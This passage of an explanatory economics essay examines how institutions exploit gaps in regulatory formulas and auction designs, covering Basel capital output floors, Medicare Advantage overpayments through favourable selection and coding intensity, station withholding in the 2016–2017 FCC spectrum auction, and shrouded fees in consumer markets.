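| All | 1,003 | 45.6 | 80.3 | 80.2 |

The flat charge gets the total almost exactly right, partly by luck, but it requires €11 billion too much capital for the safest loans and €10 billion too little for the riskiest. A bank could exploit that without reporting anything false, by selling its safe loans and making risky ones at higher interest. Regulators adopted Basel II largely because the first accord had encouraged this. The table holds the loans fixed, so it makes the flat charge look more accurate than it would be in practice, as a backtest on old data does for a model.

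The gap in a simple rule is easy to see. Anyone can work out that a flat 8% charge favours risky companies, and supervisors can watch for banks that move towards them. Researchers needed a national loan register and years of work to find the gap in a bank's own model. That seems a good reason to limit how much models can reduce capital requirements, though not necessarily to abolish them.

An "output floor" does this by stopping a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below a fixed fraction of the figure under the standard approach. The Basel Committee set that fraction at 72.5% in 2017. For a bank whose loans all have a standard weight of 100%, reporting a default probability of 0.5% instead of 1% would then cut the average weight from 92.3% to 72.5%, compared with 69.6% without the floor, so most of the incentive to underreport remains. The floor has a much larger effect on a bank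 that reports very safe loans. Applied to the German totals, it would have raised required capital from €45.6 billion to about €58 billion, roughly a third of the way to the €80.3 billion implied by actual defaults.

In Colliard's model, a floor also makes the safest banks lend less, which raises interest rates on loans. The higher rates encourage riskier banks that the floor doesn't bind to lend more, and they understate their risk further to do it. He would rather make requirements less sensitive to reported risk across the whole range, or penalise banks whose losses turn out to be improbable under their own models. Regulators already use similar penalties for trading risk, and research that Colliard cites found that banks' reported trading risks before the financial crisis were, if anything, too high. Penalties are harder to use for loans, because by the time losses reveal that a model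 was bad, the bank may have no money left to pay.

The European Union began phasing in the output floor in 2025 at 50%. It stands at 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Britain's version starts in January 2027. In the United States, a 2010 law known as the Collins amendment already prevents large banks from using their models to go below the standard requirement. American regulators proposed in July 2023 to stop using banks' own models for credit risk, as part of a package that would also have raised capital requirements. Banks campaigned hard against the proposal. A revision outlined in September 2024 roughly halved the increase for the largest banks, and the Federal Reserve's new leadership then began work on replacing the revision.

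## Medicare Advantage: a payment formula and the patients it misprices

In Medicare Advantage, an American health insurance programme, the government predicts what each patient will cost and pays a private insurer accordingly. Insurers can still influence the result, because they report the patients' diagnoses and can affect who joins. The payments are right on average only if the formula's errors are unrelated to who enrols and which diagnoses insurers report.

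Medicare is the federal insurance programme for Americans over 65 and some younger disabled people. Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Patients can instead choose a private Medicare Advantage plan, which must cover the same services but may restrict the choice of doctors, and often adds benefits such as dental care. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, reports in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that 55% of eligible people were in private plans in 2025, and projects that Medicare will pay those plans $615 billion in 2026.

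### How a risk score sets the payment

Medicare pays a plan a fixed amount for each member, however much care that member turns out to need:

payment = base rate × risk score.

The base rate starts with the plan's bid, its own estimate of the cost of covering an average patient. A plan that bids below a ceiling set for its county also receives a "rebate", typically 65% or 70% of the difference, and must spend most of it on extra benefits.

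The risk score adjusts the base rate for the patient's health, a practice called risk adjustment. An average patient has a score of 1, and a patient with twice the predicted cost has a score of 2. The formula uses age, sex, a few other personal facts and the previous year's diagnoses, which it groups into categories. Chronic kidney disease, for example, has four categories, and only the most severe one that applies to a patient counts toward the score.

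The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, uses the spending of patients in traditional Medicare to work out how much each category should add to the payment. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* identifies the core assumption that a plan member with certain diagnoses is as healthy, and so as costly, as a patient in traditional Medicare with the same diagnoses.

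The model gap for a member is therefore the payment minus what traditional Medicare would have spent on the same person. It can arise in two ways. Favourable selection means the people who join private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict. Coding intensity means the same person has more diagnoses recorded in a private plan, and so a higher score.

### Why sicker patients can be more profitable

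Suppose the formula pays $10,000 a year for people with one score, who actually cost between $6,000 and $14,000. For people with a higher score it pays $30,000, and they cost between $15,000 and $45,000. If costs are spread evenly across each range, both payments are correct on average, and a plan that enrols everyone gains nothing from the formula's errors. A plan that manages to attract the cheaper members of a group does gain:

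| Whom the plan enrols | Gain per member at the lower score | Gain per member at the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone except the costliest tenth | $400 | $1,500 |
| Only the cheaper half | $2,000 | $7,500 |

The cheaper half of the first group costs $8,000 on average, $2,000 less than the payment. The cheaper half of the second group costs $22,500 on average, $7,500 less than the payment for that group. The gain is larger at the higher score because costs there span $30,000 instead of $8,000.

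*How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2014) found the same pattern in real Medicare spending. A plan that avoided the most expensive tenth of patients would gain over $5,000 per member at a risk score of 2 and over $9,000 at a score of 5. At a score of 0.5, it could gain at most about $3,500, even on a member who needed no care. The 1% of patients with the highest scores were an exception, because the formula underpaid for them by almost $6,000 on average.

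A formula that takes more account of illness can therefore end up costing the government more. Brown and colleagues show how with three equally common kinds of patient:

| | Healthy | Cancer, in remission | Cancer, in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Overpayment if Medicare pays 8 for everyone | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| Overpayment if Medicare pays 5 without cancer and 9.5 with it | 0 | 3.5 | −3.5 |
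| Plan's cost of attracting this kind of patient | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Under the flat payment, plans recruit healthy people and Medicare overpays by 3 for each. Once the payment adjusts for cancer, healthy people are no longer profitable, so plans look for patients in remission and Medicare overpays by 3.5. The plan's profit falls from 2 to 1.5 because finding them costs more.

The result depends on how much costs vary among people with the same diagnosis. If the two kinds of cancer patient cost 7 and 12 instead of 6 and 13, plans still recruit those in remission, but the overpayment falls to 2.5 and the new formula saves money.

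### The 2004 reform

Until 2004, Medicare based its payments to insurers mostly on age, sex and similar facts, which explained about 1% of the variation in patients' spending. The 2004 formula added about 70 disease categories and explained 11%. Medicare phased it in, giving it a weight of 30% in 2004 and 100% from 2007. Earlier research suggested that insurers could predict at least 20% to 25% of the variation, so they could still select profitable patients under the new formula.

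Brown and colleagues used a survey of about 11,000 Medicare patients a year from 1994 to 2006. Private plans didn't report what their members cost, so the economists took people who had spent a full year in traditional Medicare and compared those who then joined a private plan with those who stayed. They also applied the new formula to records from before the reform to calculate what people's scores would have been.

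| People who joined a plan, compared with those who stayed | Before the reform | Change after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to Medicare in the previous year | $2,847 lower | $173 lower still (not statistically significant) |
| Risk score under the new formula | 0.305 lower | 0.106 higher |
| Cost in the previous year, given the risk score | $172 higher (not statistically significant) | $1,218 lower |

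After the reform, the people joining private plans had higher risk scores, but their costs were still just as far below those of people who stayed in traditional Medicare. The last row shows that the new score would have predicted the costs of people who joined before 2004 almost exactly, so it would have removed most of the overpayment if the same kinds of people had kept joining.

The size of the change is uncertain. Only 464 people in the comparison joined a plan after the reform, and the 95% confidence interval for the $1,218 estimate runs from about $30 to $2,400.

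The economists therefore also looked at deaths, which the survey recorded for everyone and which predicted spending better than the risk score did. Members of private plans were about 1.4 percentage points less likely to die in a given year, both before and after the reform. The old score accounted for about three quarters of that difference and the new one for less than 30%. Brown and colleagues calculate that the change in selection raised overpayments by $317 per member per year.

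Medicare also increased its payments to all plans during these years, partly to make up for the money the plans expected to lose from the reform. With those increases included, overpayments rose by $736 to $988 per member, and the lower figure was about 9% of average spending per patient in traditional Medicare. More than half of the rise therefore came from policymakers' decision to raise payments. The paper's abstract makes a weaker claim, that there is "no evidence" of a net reduction in overpayments.

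The study covers only the first three years of the new formula. Brown and colleagues cite a later study that found less selection in 2007 and 2008, and a MedPAC analysis that found about as much selection as before. Less selection would be consistent with their theory, because a plan that earns a generous margin on all its enrollees has little reason to select among them.

Updating the formula can make the problem worse. CMS recalculates the payment for each disease from the costs of patients who remain in traditional Medicare. If the least expensive patients with a disease have left for private plans, those who remain cost more on average, so the update raises the payment for a disease that Medicare already overpays for.

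### Recording more diagnoses

A plan can also earn more for a member it already has, because each additional diagnosis that counts towards the score raises its payment. Most doctors in traditional Medicare earn the same whether or not they record every illness, so they often leave some out.

Geruso and Layton (2020) estimate in *Upcoding* that people in private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare. If Medicare would otherwise pay $10,000 a year for a patient, the extra coding adds $600 to $1,600. *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion* (UT News, 2015) reports that scores were highest at the plans most closely integrated with their doctors, such as doctor-owned plans.

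Even a correct diagnosis can create a gap between the cost the formula predicts and what the patient actually costs. Suppose doctors in traditional Medicare record a certain disease only when it is serious, and patients with that diagnosis cost $3,000 a year more than others. The formula will then add $3,000 to the annual payment for every patient with the diagnosis. A private plan that examines all its members also finds mild cases, which cost only $500 a year more. The plan's records are more complete than traditional Medicare's, but Medicare overpays it by $2,500 a year for each mild case.

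Plans find additional diagnoses in two main ways, according to *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity*, an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. They offer members rewards for completing health risk assessments, and they review medical records, sometimes with AI tools, for conditions that the doctor didn't report to the insurer. Diagnoses added through these record reviews increase the payment for one in six members.

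### The $76 billion estimate

In March 2026, MedPAC projected that Medicare would pay private plans 14%, or $76 billion, more that year than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. Favourable selection accounts for about 11 percentage points ($57 billion) and coding for about 4 ($22 billion). Without these two effects, the plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.

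MedPAC expects Medicare Advantage members' risk scores to be about 10% higher in 2026 than those of similar patients in traditional Medicare. CMS cuts all plans' scores by 5.9%, the minimum the law requires, which leaves a gap of about 4 points. A uniform cut can't be right for every plan. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut, while eight insurers had scores more than 20% above the traditional Medicare level.

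A year earlier, MedPAC had projected an overpayment of 20% for 2025. It has since revised that figure to 17%, because newer data showed that risk scores had been growing more slowly than it thought. This correction accounts for about half of the apparent drop from 20% to 14%. The other half reflects the last stage of V28, a new version of the formula that CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026. In dollars, the revised estimate for 2025 is also $76 billion, so the overpayment stayed the same while total payments to plans grew.

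V28 dropped about 2,000 diagnosis codes that CMS considered especially easy to exploit. Geruso had made a similar recommendation in 2015, that payment formulas give less weight to the conditions insurers and doctors can most easily manipulate. The change had the largest effect on the insurers that coded most, according to a research poster comparing the old and new versions (MedPAC 2026). For insurers whose scores had been 5% to 10% above the traditional level, the new version reduced the excess by 5 points, compared with 23 points for those more than 25% above it.

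Plans responded to the lower scores by reducing their bids, which kept their rebates at a record level. MedPAC's figures suggest that, on average, plans could absorb the loss without cutting the money available for extra benefits.

### The 2026 dispute

In January 2026, CMS officials published a much lower estimate of the effect of coding. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) explain in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* that the officials applied V28 to 2022 diagnoses. The difference in coding fell by about half, and after the 5.9% cut, only 1.5 to 2 percentage points remained.

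The Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, used this figure against MedPAC. A memo for the group, *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), contrasted the 1.5% to 2% with the 10% that MedPAC had "previously estimated", but the 10% was for the old formula. The memo is dated the day MedPAC published its new estimate of 4%.

In the USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026), Lieberman and Ginsburg point out that CMS also estimated 10% for 2022 under the old formula. They consider the two new estimates broadly consistent, since both use MedPAC's method but MedPAC's estimate allows for growth in coding after 2022. Adler and colleagues add that the officials' calculation assumes insurers didn't respond to V28, so it probably overstates the new formula's effectiveness. Even if the officials are right, their lower estimate would reduce the $76 billion by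 only about $11 billion to $14 billion.

Selection accounts for three quarters of the total and is harder to measure, because nobody can observe what a plan's members would have cost in traditional Medicare. MedPAC starts by comparing the costs of people who later switched from traditional Medicare to a plan with those of people who stayed. Only about a third of plan members are switchers, so MedPAC uses other studies to estimate selection among the rest.

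Insurers' trade groups paid for two reports that dispute the result. One, by the data company Inovalon, concluded that private plans attract patients who are more expensive than average for their scores. Lieberman and Ginsburg reply that it followed only 10,287 plan members, all of whom joined within three months of turning 65 and had been continuously insured for three years before that. The other, by FTI Consulting, criticised MedPAC for relying on records from traditional Medicare. Lieberman and Ginsburg answer that the plans' records aren't complete enough to replace them. Lieberman and Ginsburg aren't neutral, since Ginsburg is a former vice chair of MedPAC and FTI had also attacked their research, but their objection to the Inovalon sample is sound.

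A more serious challenge came in July from researchers at Humana, a large insurer that sells these plans. In *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*, Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues (2026) compared switchers with other members, using plans' records of treatment priced at traditional Medicare's rates. Relative to their risk scores, the other members cost more than switchers, at least at younger ages. Bozzi and colleagues estimate that selection raised payments by 4.9% to 5.8% between 2020 and 2022. When they tried to reproduce MedPAC's earlier method, they got 8.2% to 8.8%.

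They acknowledge that their comparison will be wrong if some plans' records omit treatments, or if plans restrict care or record diagnoses differently for the two groups. Reducing MedPAC's 2026 figure for selection by the same proportion would lower the total overpayment by roughly $18 billion to $23 billion, which would still leave more than $50 billion.

MedPAC also checks its estimates of selection and coding against plans' bids, in which plans state what they expect to spend on medical care. If there were no selection or extra coding, the bids would imply that plans treat their members for 28% less than traditional Medicare would spend. Recent studies put the saving at only 12% to 16%. With MedPAC's estimates included, the bids imply a saving of 18%, much closer to the studies' range.

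### How much of the overpayment is exploitation?

MedPAC's $76 billion figure measures how much Medicare overpays, whatever the reason. It includes payments for invented diagnoses, for real illnesses that a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have recorded, and for members who don't like going to the doctor. MedPAC says these causes often can't be separated with the available data, so the total does not measure deliberate exploitation.

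Selection can occur without any effort by the insurer. People who rarely need care may not mind a restricted list of doctors, while those who fall ill may come to resent it. Brown and colleagues found that good health was more strongly associated with satisfaction in private plans than in traditional Medicare, and that members in poor health were especially likely to leave.

But some of the selection after 2004 followed the formula's errors closely. The new formula put breast, prostate and colorectal cancer in a single category, although breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After the reform, women in this category became more likely to join private plans, but men did not. Brown and colleagues then split patients with the ten most common conditions into 20 groups by sex. After 2004, people in the groups for which the formula overpaid most were more likely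 to join a plan. This pattern was absent before 2004, when those errors didn't yet affect payments.

One would expect this kind of change if plans were aiming their advertising or benefits at profitable patients. Insurers had the data to do so, and the law lets them choose where to advertise even though they must accept everyone who applies. Thomas Scully, who ran CMS from 2001 to 2003, later said that risk adjustment had "totally flipped all of the incentives in Medicare for insurance companies". Still, the study doesn't identify what any particular plan did to attract these patients.

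The insurer's own actions are easier to see in coding. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) estimates that extra coding brought insurers $33 billion in 2021, and that 42% of it went to UnitedHealth. Kaiser Permanente coded only slightly more than traditional Medicare, although it is closely integrated with its doctors. Such large differences between insurers under the same formula suggest that heavy coding is mostly a choice, but they don't show that the diagnoses are false.

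There is less evidence about whether the diagnoses are accurate. CMS has audited relatively few plans, though MedPAC says the results show significant problems with diagnoses that patients' medical records don't support. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* finds that the plans that code most heavily are less likely to give members the treatments that match their recorded conditions. Plans could produce that pattern by inventing diagnoses or by searching thoroughly for mild cases that need no treatment.

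Competition pressures even reluctant insurers to code more, because a plan with higher scores can afford better benefits and win members from a plan that codes less. MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran said the system creates "irresistible incentives to play the game", according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts to Curb Costs*.

For the same reason, the insurers don't keep the whole $76 billion as profit. Much of it pays for the extra benefits that attract members, which Medicare funds through rebates averaging $2,660 per member in 2026. Taxpayers cover most of the overpayment, but MedPAC estimates that it also raises each Medicare patient's premiums by about $175 a year. People in traditional Medicare pay this increase too, though they receive none of the extra benefits.

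## The US spectrum auction of 2016 to 2017: owners of several stations

Medicare needs a formula because it can't observe what each patient will cost. A buyer can avoid using a formula by holding an auction, in which the sellers' bids set the price. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of American airwaves, opened an auction designed so that no seller could gain by exaggerating the lowest price it would accept. The design assumed that each bidder had one television station to sell, but many had several.

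### How the auction worked

A television licence gives a station the right to broadcast on certain radio frequencies in one area. By 2010 only about 10% of households with a television received programmes over the air, while mobile phone companies badly wanted more frequencies, or "spectrum". In 2012 Congress authorised the FCC to buy licences from stations willing to give them up, move the remaining stations into fewer channels and sell the cleared spectrum to phone companies.

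The FCC couldn't just buy the cheapest licences, because nearby stations interfere with each other on the same or neighbouring channels. The channels of the stations that stayed on air had to satisfy more than a million interference constraints, according to *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (Milgrom and Segal, 2019). Both economists advised the FCC on the auction's design.

The FCC offered each station a high opening price and then lowered it in rounds. After each cut, a station could accept the new price or leave the auction for good and stay on air. Whenever a station left, software checked whether each of the others could still have a channel. If one couldn't, its price stopped falling and it sold its licence at that price. The FCC set all the offers from a single base price that fell each round, scaled by each station's "broadcast volume", which depended on how many people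 it reached and how many other stations it could interfere with.

If the stations' total price exceeded what phone companies would pay, the FCC reduced the amount of spectrum it was trying to clear and resumed the bidding. This happened three times:

| Spectrum to be cleared | Total price for the stations | Phone companies' bids |
|---|---|---|
| 126 megahertz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 114 megahertz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
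| 108 megahertz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 84 megahertz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

When the auction closed in March 2017, 145 stations had agreed to go off the air and 30 to move to less valuable frequencies. Most of the money left over went to the US Treasury, so taxpayers bore most of the cost of any overpayment to stations.

### Why an owner of one station should bid truthfully

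Suppose a station is worth $40 million to its owner. If the owner leaves the auction while the price is above $40 million, they give up a chance to sell at a profit. If they stay after the price falls below $40 million, they may have to sell at a loss. The owner can't lose money by staying until the price falls below $40 million and then leaving.

Milgrom and Segal prove that the best possible result of either deviation is no better than the worst possible result of bidding truthfully. This makes the auction strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The owner only needs to know that its price will never rise and that it can leave whenever the price falls. It doesn't need to understand how the FCC chooses prices, or even trust the FCC to follow its own rules.

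The proof applies to "single-minded" bidders, who have one thing to sell. When a station leaves the auction, it may stop another station's price from falling. The owner of the first station gains from this only if they also own the second.

### Withholding a station

Suppose stations A, B and C are worth 10, 40 and 60 to their owners. The opening price is 100 for each, and only one of them can stay on air. If each station has a different owner, C's owner leaves the auction when the price falls to 60 and keeps the station on air. No channel is left for A and B, so the government buys their licences for 60 each.

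Suppose one company owns both A and B. If it bids truthfully, it gains 50 on A and 20 on B. If it instead withdraws B at the opening price, B takes the only channel, and the government must buy A and C for 100 each.

| | Truthful bidding | B withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Station that stays on air | C, worth 60 | B, worth 40 |
| Gain to the owner of A and B | 70 | 90 |
| Gain to the owner of C | 0 | 40 |
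| Government's bill | 120 | 200 |

The government pays 80 more for the same cleared spectrum, so the model gap grows by 80. The company that withholds B gets only 20 of the 80. C's owner, who did nothing unusual, gets 40, and the remaining 20 is lost because a more valuable station has closed.

Withholding B costs its owner the profit of 20 on selling it and adds 40 to the price of A. If A's broadcast volume were twice as large, so that its price was always double B's, withholding B would add 80 to the price of A and still cost the owner 20. An owner therefore gains most by withholding a station with a low broadcast volume and selling one with a high volume. Withholding isn't always profitable, however. If C were worth 90, truthful bidding would bring 90 for each licence, and the owner would give up a profit of 50 on B to gain only 10 more on A.

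An owner with several stations could influence the prices it received, unlike an owner with only one. In August 2016, however, after the first stage had ended at $86 billion, an FCC spokesman said that broadcasters could not influence their prices, according to New America's *Broadcasters Can't Control Incentive Prices* (2016).

Withholding also seems to have been legal. A station owner who leaves an auction early makes no statement about what the station is worth, whereas Enron's traders had filed false schedules. Two former FCC staff members, writing for the Quello Center at Michigan State University, pointed out that each owner withholds without colluding, so antitrust law can't easily prevent it.

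### Who owned several stations?

*Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,670 stations in the ultra-high-frequency (UHF) band, which received almost all the money. They had 482 owners, 180 of whom owned more than one station. In 124 of 202 local markets, at least one owner had two or more stations.

The FCC limited joint ownership within a market, but it wrote the limits to protect advertisers and didn't apply them to low-power stations. Between 2011 and 2015, three private equity firms bought 48 stations, 33 of them low-power, for about $380 million. Many of the stations were failing. The FCC welcomed such investors because it feared that "sentimental" owners, such as churches and colleges, would refuse to sell.

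| Firm | Stations bought | Cost ($ millions) | Sold in the auction | Received ($ millions) | Sold soon afterwards | Received ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocusPoint | 10 | 56 | 2 | 15 | 7 | 27 |
| NRJ | 15 | 245 | 7 | 640 | 7 | 94 |
| OTA | 23 | 79 | 10 | 441 | 12 | 38 |

Milgrom and Segal write that market power became a bigger concern after the design was mostly complete, as investors bought several stations in the same market. But these three firms owned only 4% of the stations that belonged to chains. Most joint ownership was long-standing, so the FCC could have planned for it.

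The three private equity firms kept more than half of their stations and then sold most of those at a loss. Doraszelski and colleagues argue that firms hoping only to resell their stations to the FCC at a profit wouldn't have done this. This is weak evidence of withholding, because most stations in the auction failed to sell. Only 175 of the 1,029 participating stations sold, or 17%, compared with 40% of the private equity firms' stations. In the economists' simulation, the three firms sell about 18.7 stations if everyone bids truthfully and about 18.5 if owners withhold. They actually sold 19, which is consistent with either account.

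The firms' profits aren't conclusive evidence of strategic bidding either. In *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, a plain-language summary published by Microeconomic Insights, the same economists say they believe OTA could not have earned its 509% return without highly strategic bidding. But in their simulation, withholding raises OTA's receipts only from $51 million to $60 million. OTA actually received $441 million, so most of its profit must come from something the simulation leaves out or underestimates.

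### What the bids show

Better evidence became available in April 2019, when the FCC published the losing bids after keeping them confidential for two years (Broadcast Law Blog, *FCC Makes Available TV Incentive Auction Information for Non-Winning Bidders*, 2019). *Supply Reduction in the Broadcast Incentive Auction* (Aperjis, Ausubel and Baranov, 2019) compared these bids with the prices at which owners later resold their stations.

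OTA bought 11 Pittsburgh stations in 2013 for $8.6 million. It sold five in the auction for $73.9 million and withdrew the other six at prices totalling $272.8 million. In November 2017 it resold five of those six for $275,000 in total, and it appears to have let the sixth licence lapse. Aperjis and colleagues acknowledge that OTA may have rushed the sale for tax reasons, but they calculate that, even allowing for this, the stations' true value could hardly have exceeded one or two million dollars.

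Prices would probably have kept falling if OTA had stayed, so it didn't give up $272.8 million by withdrawing. But an owner bidding truthfully would have stayed until the prices were close to what the stations were worth. The timing is also suspicious. OTA withdrew one Pittsburgh station in each of rounds 2, 3 and 4. These withdrawals didn't stop the prices of its other stations there from falling, and it withdrew no more until round 22.

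The Pittsburgh bids are strong evidence that OTA was withholding stations to raise the prices of its other stations, but they don't show how much it gained. The effect is easier to see in Los Angeles. When another owner, Venture Technologies, withdrew one of its two stations there at about $50 million, the price of the other apparently stopped falling immediately, at $64 million.

Aperjis and colleagues also looked for early withdrawals across the whole auction. Of the 930 UHF stations that took part, 366 could interfere with another station that the same owner had entered. Of these 366, 23 (6.3%) had left by the end of round 2, compared with 11 (2.0%) of the other 564. The broadcaster Entravision withdrew eight of its 23 stations in the first round, and all eight could interfere with an Entravision station that remained.

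Central Michigan University entered five stations and withdrew four in the first round. Aperjis and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to raise the price of the fifth, but the university may have valued each of the four at more than its opening price. Only a later resale, like OTA's, gives an independent check on what a station was worth to its owner.

### Estimating the cost

Doraszelski and colleagues simulated the auction to estimate what the government would have paid if every owner had bid truthfully, which can't be worked out from the bids alone. They estimated each station's value from its likely cash flow and the prices at which similar stations had sold, or from its licence and tower alone if those were worth more. To allow for uncertainty, they drew 100 sets of values.

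For each set of values, they ran the auction with every station bidding truthfully. They then let anyone who owned several stations in one market choose which to withhold. They looked for equilibria, which are combinations of choices in which no owner could gain by changing only its own choice. This took more than five million runs. Many sets of values had more than one equilibrium, so the results below are averages.

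| Simulation | Truthful bidding | With withholding | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 megahertz, all eligible stations take part | $15.8 billion | $22.5 billion | 42.4% |
| 84 megahertz, all eligible stations take part | $2.5 billion | $2.8 billion | 13.5% |
| 84 megahertz, only actual participants take part | $4.3 billion | $4.8 billion | 9.8% |

The paper's headline range of 13.5% to 42.4% covers two different auctions. The 42.4% is for the 126-megahertz target, which the FCC abandoned, so it doesn't apply to the money the FCC spent. Withholding a station raises the price more when the target is higher, because the FCC then has to buy stations that are worth more and whose values are further apart.

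In the 84-megahertz simulation, owners need to withhold only about 29 stations to produce the 13.5% increase. Owners with only one station in a market receive 12.9% more without doing anything, close to the 14.5% increase for owners with several.

An owner may gain much less from withholding a station than the government loses. In one simulated auction in Philadelphia, with the 126-megahertz target, NRJ withholds a station worth $230,000. It gives up a profit of $40.6 million on that station but earns $51.8 million more on its other one, for a net gain of about $11 million. The government's bill in Philadelphia rises by $539 million.

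The simulation predicts total payments of $2.8 billion, far below the $10.1 billion the FCC paid. Counting only the stations that took part closes some of the gap. Owners may explain some of the rest by withholding a station in one market to raise prices in a neighboring market, which the main simulation rules out. Letting NRJ do this with one station in Harrisburg raised simulated payments in Philadelphia by 6.3%. Some of the estimated station values are also very inaccurate. The simulation values the CBS station in Los Angeles at $3.3 billion, but its owner was willing to sell until the price fell to $205 million.

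The estimate has also changed since an earlier draft, in which Doraszelski and colleagues put the increase at 7.0% to 20.7%. If withholding raised the actual payments by 9.8% to 13.5%, it added between $0.9 billion and $1.2 billion. That range is rough, because the model's total is so far off that its percentage may be wrong too.

According to the plain-language summary, withholding may also have left the FCC with less spectrum to sell, but a large reduction is doubtful according to the paper itself. At the 108-megahertz stage, stations were asking $40.3 billion and phone companies were offering $19.7 billion. Even if withholding had inflated the stations' price by the full 42.4%, the price without it would have been about $28 billion, still well above the phone companies' offer.

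### Rules that would have made withholding harder

Doraszelski and colleagues tested a rule under which an owner who withholds a station must also withhold any other station it owns with a higher broadcast volume. This stops an owner from keeping a small station off the market to raise the price of a big one. In the simulation, the rule cuts the increase in payments from 13.5% to 3.9% when the FCC clears 84 megahertz, and from 42.4% to 4.6% when it clears 126.

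The rule could also stop honest sales. A college that wanted to keep a small campus station and sell a larger one would have to keep both. The economists don't know whether the rule would survive a legal challenge. They also assume that ownership stays the same, but investors who knew the rule in advance could look for pairs of stations that it doesn't affect.

Another option is to tolerate more interference. The FCC guaranteed that a station moved to a new channel would lose no more than 0.5% of the people it served. Raising the limit to 2% or 10% would let stations fit together in more ways, so withholding any one of them would have less effect. The average Philadelphia station would have 49 interference constraints at 2% and 33 at 10%, instead of 63, and simulated payments fall. But some viewers would lose their signal, and Congress had told the FCC to preserve stations' existing audiences.

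Aperjis and colleagues propose a more radical change. Owners would still bid separately for each station, but the government would calculate one payment for everything an owner sells. In a Vickrey auction, a seller with one item receives the highest price at which the buyer would still have chosen it. Aperjis and colleagues apply this rule to an owner's stations as a group. The owner's payment depends on how much more the other stations would cost the government if all of this owner's stations stayed on air. Withholding one station then can't raise the payment for another, and truthful bidding is best even for an owner of several. In their small theoretical examples, the government pays far less than under the falling clock.

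This design still needs competition between owners. In the example with A, B and C, the government can't clear the spectrum without the company that owns A and B, so it has no alternative cost on which to base that company's payment.

Vickrey prices would also be extremely difficult to compute. Each comes from subtracting one enormous total from another, and Milgrom and Segal calculate that with 2,000 stations, a 1% error in one total would change a station's price by 20 times the value of an average station. Even for a reduced problem with 202 stations, computing exact Vickrey prices took more than 90 days of processor time on average, while the FCC's clock took an hour and a half. Ausubel, who had helped write the 2012 proposal for the clock, knew its advantages well.

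The designers had considered using bids in more competitive areas to cap prices in areas with little competition, but decided this would be too complex.

### The case for the simple design

The auction achieved most of what the government wanted. Phone companies got 70 megahertz of licensed spectrum, and $7.3 billion went to reduce the federal deficit, according to the trade publication Cablefax. Doraszelski and colleagues, its most detailed critics, call it "a triumph of modern market design".

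Milgrom and Segal defend the auction's simplicity as a way to attract hundreds of small broadcasters with low-value stations, few of whom would hire expensive consultants. They thought this was the hardest task. Most of these broadcasters would have no more than one station to sell in any market, so they could decide on a price and ignore everything else about the auction.

The simulation partly supports this defence. With truthful bidding, payments are $2.5 billion if every eligible station takes part and $4.3 billion if only the actual participants do. The missing stations therefore cost the government $1.8 billion, more than four times as much as withholding does. A complicated rule that stopped all withholding but deterred many small sellers could easily have cost more than it saved.

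It is unclear how many owners the simple rules attracted. About 54% of independently owned stations took part, compared with 40% of those in chains, as one would expect if simplicity mattered most to small owners. But chains also had more profitable stations to protect, and several had shown little interest in selling from the start. The rule on withholding order would have kept bidding just as simple for owners of a single station, so the need to attract small sellers is a weaker argument against that rule than against a full Vickrey auction.

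## Hidden fees and contracts: sellers who know buyers better than the model does

In the FCC's auction, the owner of a single station only had to know what it was worth. Consumers often have a harder task. Someone joining a gym has to understand the contract and predict how often they will go, while the gym can look up how often thousands of earlier members went.

Standard theory assumes that buyers take every price into account and predict their own behaviour correctly on average. If they do, governments can punish outright lies and leave the rest to competition. Here the buyer is the payer, so the model gap is what a buyer pays for something minus what it is worth to them.

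The theory also explains why sellers gain nothing by hiding prices. A rational buyer who can't see a price assumes that it is high, since a seller with a low price would advertise it. The cheapest seller therefore reveals its price, then the next cheapest, until only the most expensive is left. Gabaix and Laibson's 2006 paper, *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, reports that printer makers didn't behave this way. Ink cost about ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life, but only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. On Hewlett-Packard's website, that cost was more clicks away from a printer's page than any other information about the printer.

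### The hotel with cheap rooms

In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Unaware guests choose a hotel by its room price, then spend $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. Informed guests avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone or taking a taxi, an inconvenience equivalent to losing $10. If every guest is unaware, competition pushes the room price down to $80 and the hotel breaks even.

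A rival could charge $100 with free extras and advertise a warning about the first hotel's fees. But a guest who understands the warning can take the first hotel's $80 room, avoid the fees with $10 of inconvenience, and still be $10 better off than at the rival. The warning teaches the first hotel's customers to avoid its fees but doesn't win the rival any of them. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

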